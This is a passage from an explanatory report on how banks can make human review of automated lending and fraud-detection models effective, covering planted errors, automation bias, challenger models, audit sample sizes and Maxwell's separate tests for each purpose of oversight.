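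The ICO suggests something similar, called *mystery shopping*, in which a firm deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. In lending, the firm would have to stop planted files before they reached the accounts or a credit bureau. It would also need some skill to make them hard to recognise. The larger weakness is that a firm can only plant errors it has thought of. Starling could have planted the name of a sanctioned foreigner, but AXA Rosenberg's staff would have had to suspect a problem with percentages and decimals before they could plant one.

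Known errors are also useful in training. TechDispatch cites process-control research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training later showed less automation bias. In finance, past overrides would make good teaching material, both those that turned out well and some that didn't.

None of this helps much if the reviewer has no time. The Dutch Data Protection Authority sets no minimum time per case, but warns that daily targets can leave too little time for a careful decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, is an extreme example. According to TechDispatch, many employees processed its automated debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

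A bank with 400 files a day and enough staff to read 240 properly has to choose between hurried reviews of all 400 and careful reviews of some. Careful reviews are probably better if the bank chooses which files get them. When busy officers at the large Chinese bank rationed their own time, they cut it most for migrant workers and others with low social status.

Shortening each check costs less than hiring more reviewers. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a review that found that reducing mental load, for instance through better screens and fewer distractions, was the most effective way to reduce automation bias. They argue that a reviewer needs an output she can check, the ability to check it and conditions that allow her to do so, and that the weakest of these limits how well she can review. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only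 if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. At Wells Fargo, a link from each legal fee to the lawyer's invoice might have let reviewers check the fee quickly instead of searching through the files.

### Giving systematic errors to another team

Bank staff are no better than anyone else at noticing a biased model when they review one case at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Making the AI fair reduced gender bias, which the reviewers had not done, but it did not remove the effect of people's own prejudices (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025).

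A monitoring team should therefore look for such faults in the pooled records. It needs every output, first judgment and override, broken down by customer group. It also needs the power to stop the model. At AXA Rosenberg, the employee who found the error could only ask others to fix it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that, in hospitals, organisations may be better placed than busy physicians to spot shifts in particular groups of patients.

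The team can run a *challenger model*, a second model that scores the same cases. Dupont and colleagues warn that this is expensive, since a bank's credit model typically takes tens of employees several years to build. A simpler challenger may be enough to reveal a fault. If the two models give similar scores for most applicants but differ by four percentage points for couples, someone should check the couples' files. The AXA Rosenberg employee found the error there in a similar way.

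A challenger model can miss an error if it uses the same faulty data as the model it checks. If a second income is lost when the bank copies an application form into its database, both models will receive only one income and agree. At least some of the challenger's data should come from the original documents by a separate route.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the algorithm. It also suggests that they review random cases the algorithm did not select alongside those it did. In lending, deciding without the model keeps reviewers in practice and gives the lender decisions to compare with the model's. In payment monitoring, analysts can discover a launderer the software missed only if they also review payments that raised no alert.

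Neither method shows whether refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to grant some loans that the model rejects. If it lent to 100 couples with a predicted risk of 12%, like the baker's, it should expect 12 defaults and a loss of €100,000. If only four defaulted, the prediction would look much too high, because a correct model would produce so few defaults less than 1% of the time. The lender should choose applicants close to its cut-off, since a loan that someone can't repay harms them as well as the bank.

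### How many files an audit needs

Suppose 1% of the outputs that reviewers accept are wrong, and a team audits 300 accepted outputs at random. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it finds none, the bank has reasonable grounds to think that the error rate among all accepted outputs is below about 1%.

The bank knows much less about any one group. If couples make up 4% of applicants, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. If 1% of the outputs for couples are wrong, the chance of finding an error among those 12 is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. The team has to audit 300 couples to get the same assurance about them as about applicants overall.

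At 20 minutes per file, one sample of 300 takes 100 hours and separate samples for five groups take 500. No bank can do this for every trade and postcode. A bank can start with groups where many customers complain, reviewers' first judgments raise many doubts, or the model's results differ from its challenger's. TechDispatch recommends more sampling where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Part of the sample should remain random, because the next fault may be in a group that nobody suspects.

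The 95% chance also depends on auditors recognising an error when they see one. In the FCA experiment, only 31% of people who saw the lender's rule objected to the refusal of applicant E. If auditors did no better, the chance of catching an error in 300 files would drop from 95% to about 61%, and they would need to review about 965 files to bring it back to 95%.

A larger sample does not help auditors find some faults. If the reviewer's screen shows only one income for each couple, an auditor who sees the same screen will pass every couple's file, however many she reads. She needs the payslips to find the error, so her sample is more useful if she rebuilds the input from the original documents than if she rereads the model's output.

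Random audits are also a poor way to find very rare events. In Baudel's example, about 1.45 million payments a day raised no alert. If ten of them were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.2% chance of including one. A bank can learn more by using test payments that it knows should raise an alert and by counting alerts each day. Either check could have exposed Starling's fault years earlier.

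### Maxwell's proposal to test each purpose separately

Winston Maxwell, a law scholar at Télécom Paris, argues that human control serves three purposes: detecting errors, ensuring a fair process and establishing who is accountable. He also distinguishes control over a whole system from control over a single decision, Télécom Paris reports. He warns that the good performance that leads a firm to adopt an algorithm also makes overseers less inclined to challenge it.

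Maxwell recommends choosing a form of control to suit each purpose, separating the machine's tasks and responsibilities from the human's, and testing how well the two work together for each purpose. The table applies his proposal to the baker's bank.

| Purpose | Who could serve it | How the bank could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Reviewers for facts outside the data, and a monitoring team for faults in the model | Planted errors and audits that count both missed errors and bad overrides |
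| Ensuring a fair process | Someone the applicant can reach who can change the result | Whether applicants with relevant new facts get a different decision |
| Establishing accountability | A named executive | How long it takes from the first report of a fault to its correction |

One signature on a loan file often has to serve all three purposes. If a bank tested them separately, it might find that its reviewer is good at hearing the baker's explanation but nearly useless at finding faults in the code. It could then keep her for the first job and hire someone else for the second. Each purpose needs its own test because a cynical bank might otherwise relabel a reviewer who catches no errors as part of its "fair process".

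Whether human review passes a test depends on the standard. Schlicker and colleagues propose two. One requires people working with AI to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do no worse than people alone. When their AI was right 90% of the time, physicians working with it did worse than the AI alone. When it became unreliable, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians without it.

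A bank should test the model alone, reviewers alone and both together on the same cases, then repeat the test with a deliberately damaged model. If it makes only one of these comparisons, it could approve a bad review arrangement. No one has tested Maxwell's proposal as a whole, and doing so is harder in lending than in cardiology because lending lacks known right answers.

### When to stop reviewing every case

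Some reviews cost more than they save. Suppose a model approves a large group of low-risk loans, and one file in 500 contains news like the florist's. If catching that news saves the bank €5,000, a perfect reviewer would save an average of €10 per file. But if she spends 20 minutes on each file at €40 an hour, she costs more than €13 per file, and a real reviewer would also refuse some good borrowers.

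The best field evidence for letting a model decide is the car-loan experiment by Jansen and colleagues. The model did only slightly better than people on simple, low-risk loans, so a lender that automates those may gain mostly from lower costs. Its advantage was larger on complex loans, which is a reason not to have uninformed people second-guess a model on hard cases, but this doesn't apply to a reviewer who can call the borrower for more information.

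Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of review to the risk. For financial fraud detection, they favour having people monitor the system and step in when needed rather than judge each case. They have not tested this, and it fits some fraud decisions better than others. Software can probably dismiss thousands of weak alerts by itself if the bank audits a sample of them. Wrongly freezing all of a customer's accounts for two weeks does far more harm, so a person should review the case first.

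Removing case-by-case review is the better choice when reviewers have no information beyond what the model uses, tests show that they don't improve on its outputs, and the bank can reverse a mistake cheaply after finding it. The bank should still send a random share of cases to people who haven't seen the output, or it won't be able to tell when the model gets worse. It also has to give customers a quick way to reach someone who can change the result, which the law in Europe may require when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Most of the money saved on routine review would be well spent on these two tasks and the monitoring team.
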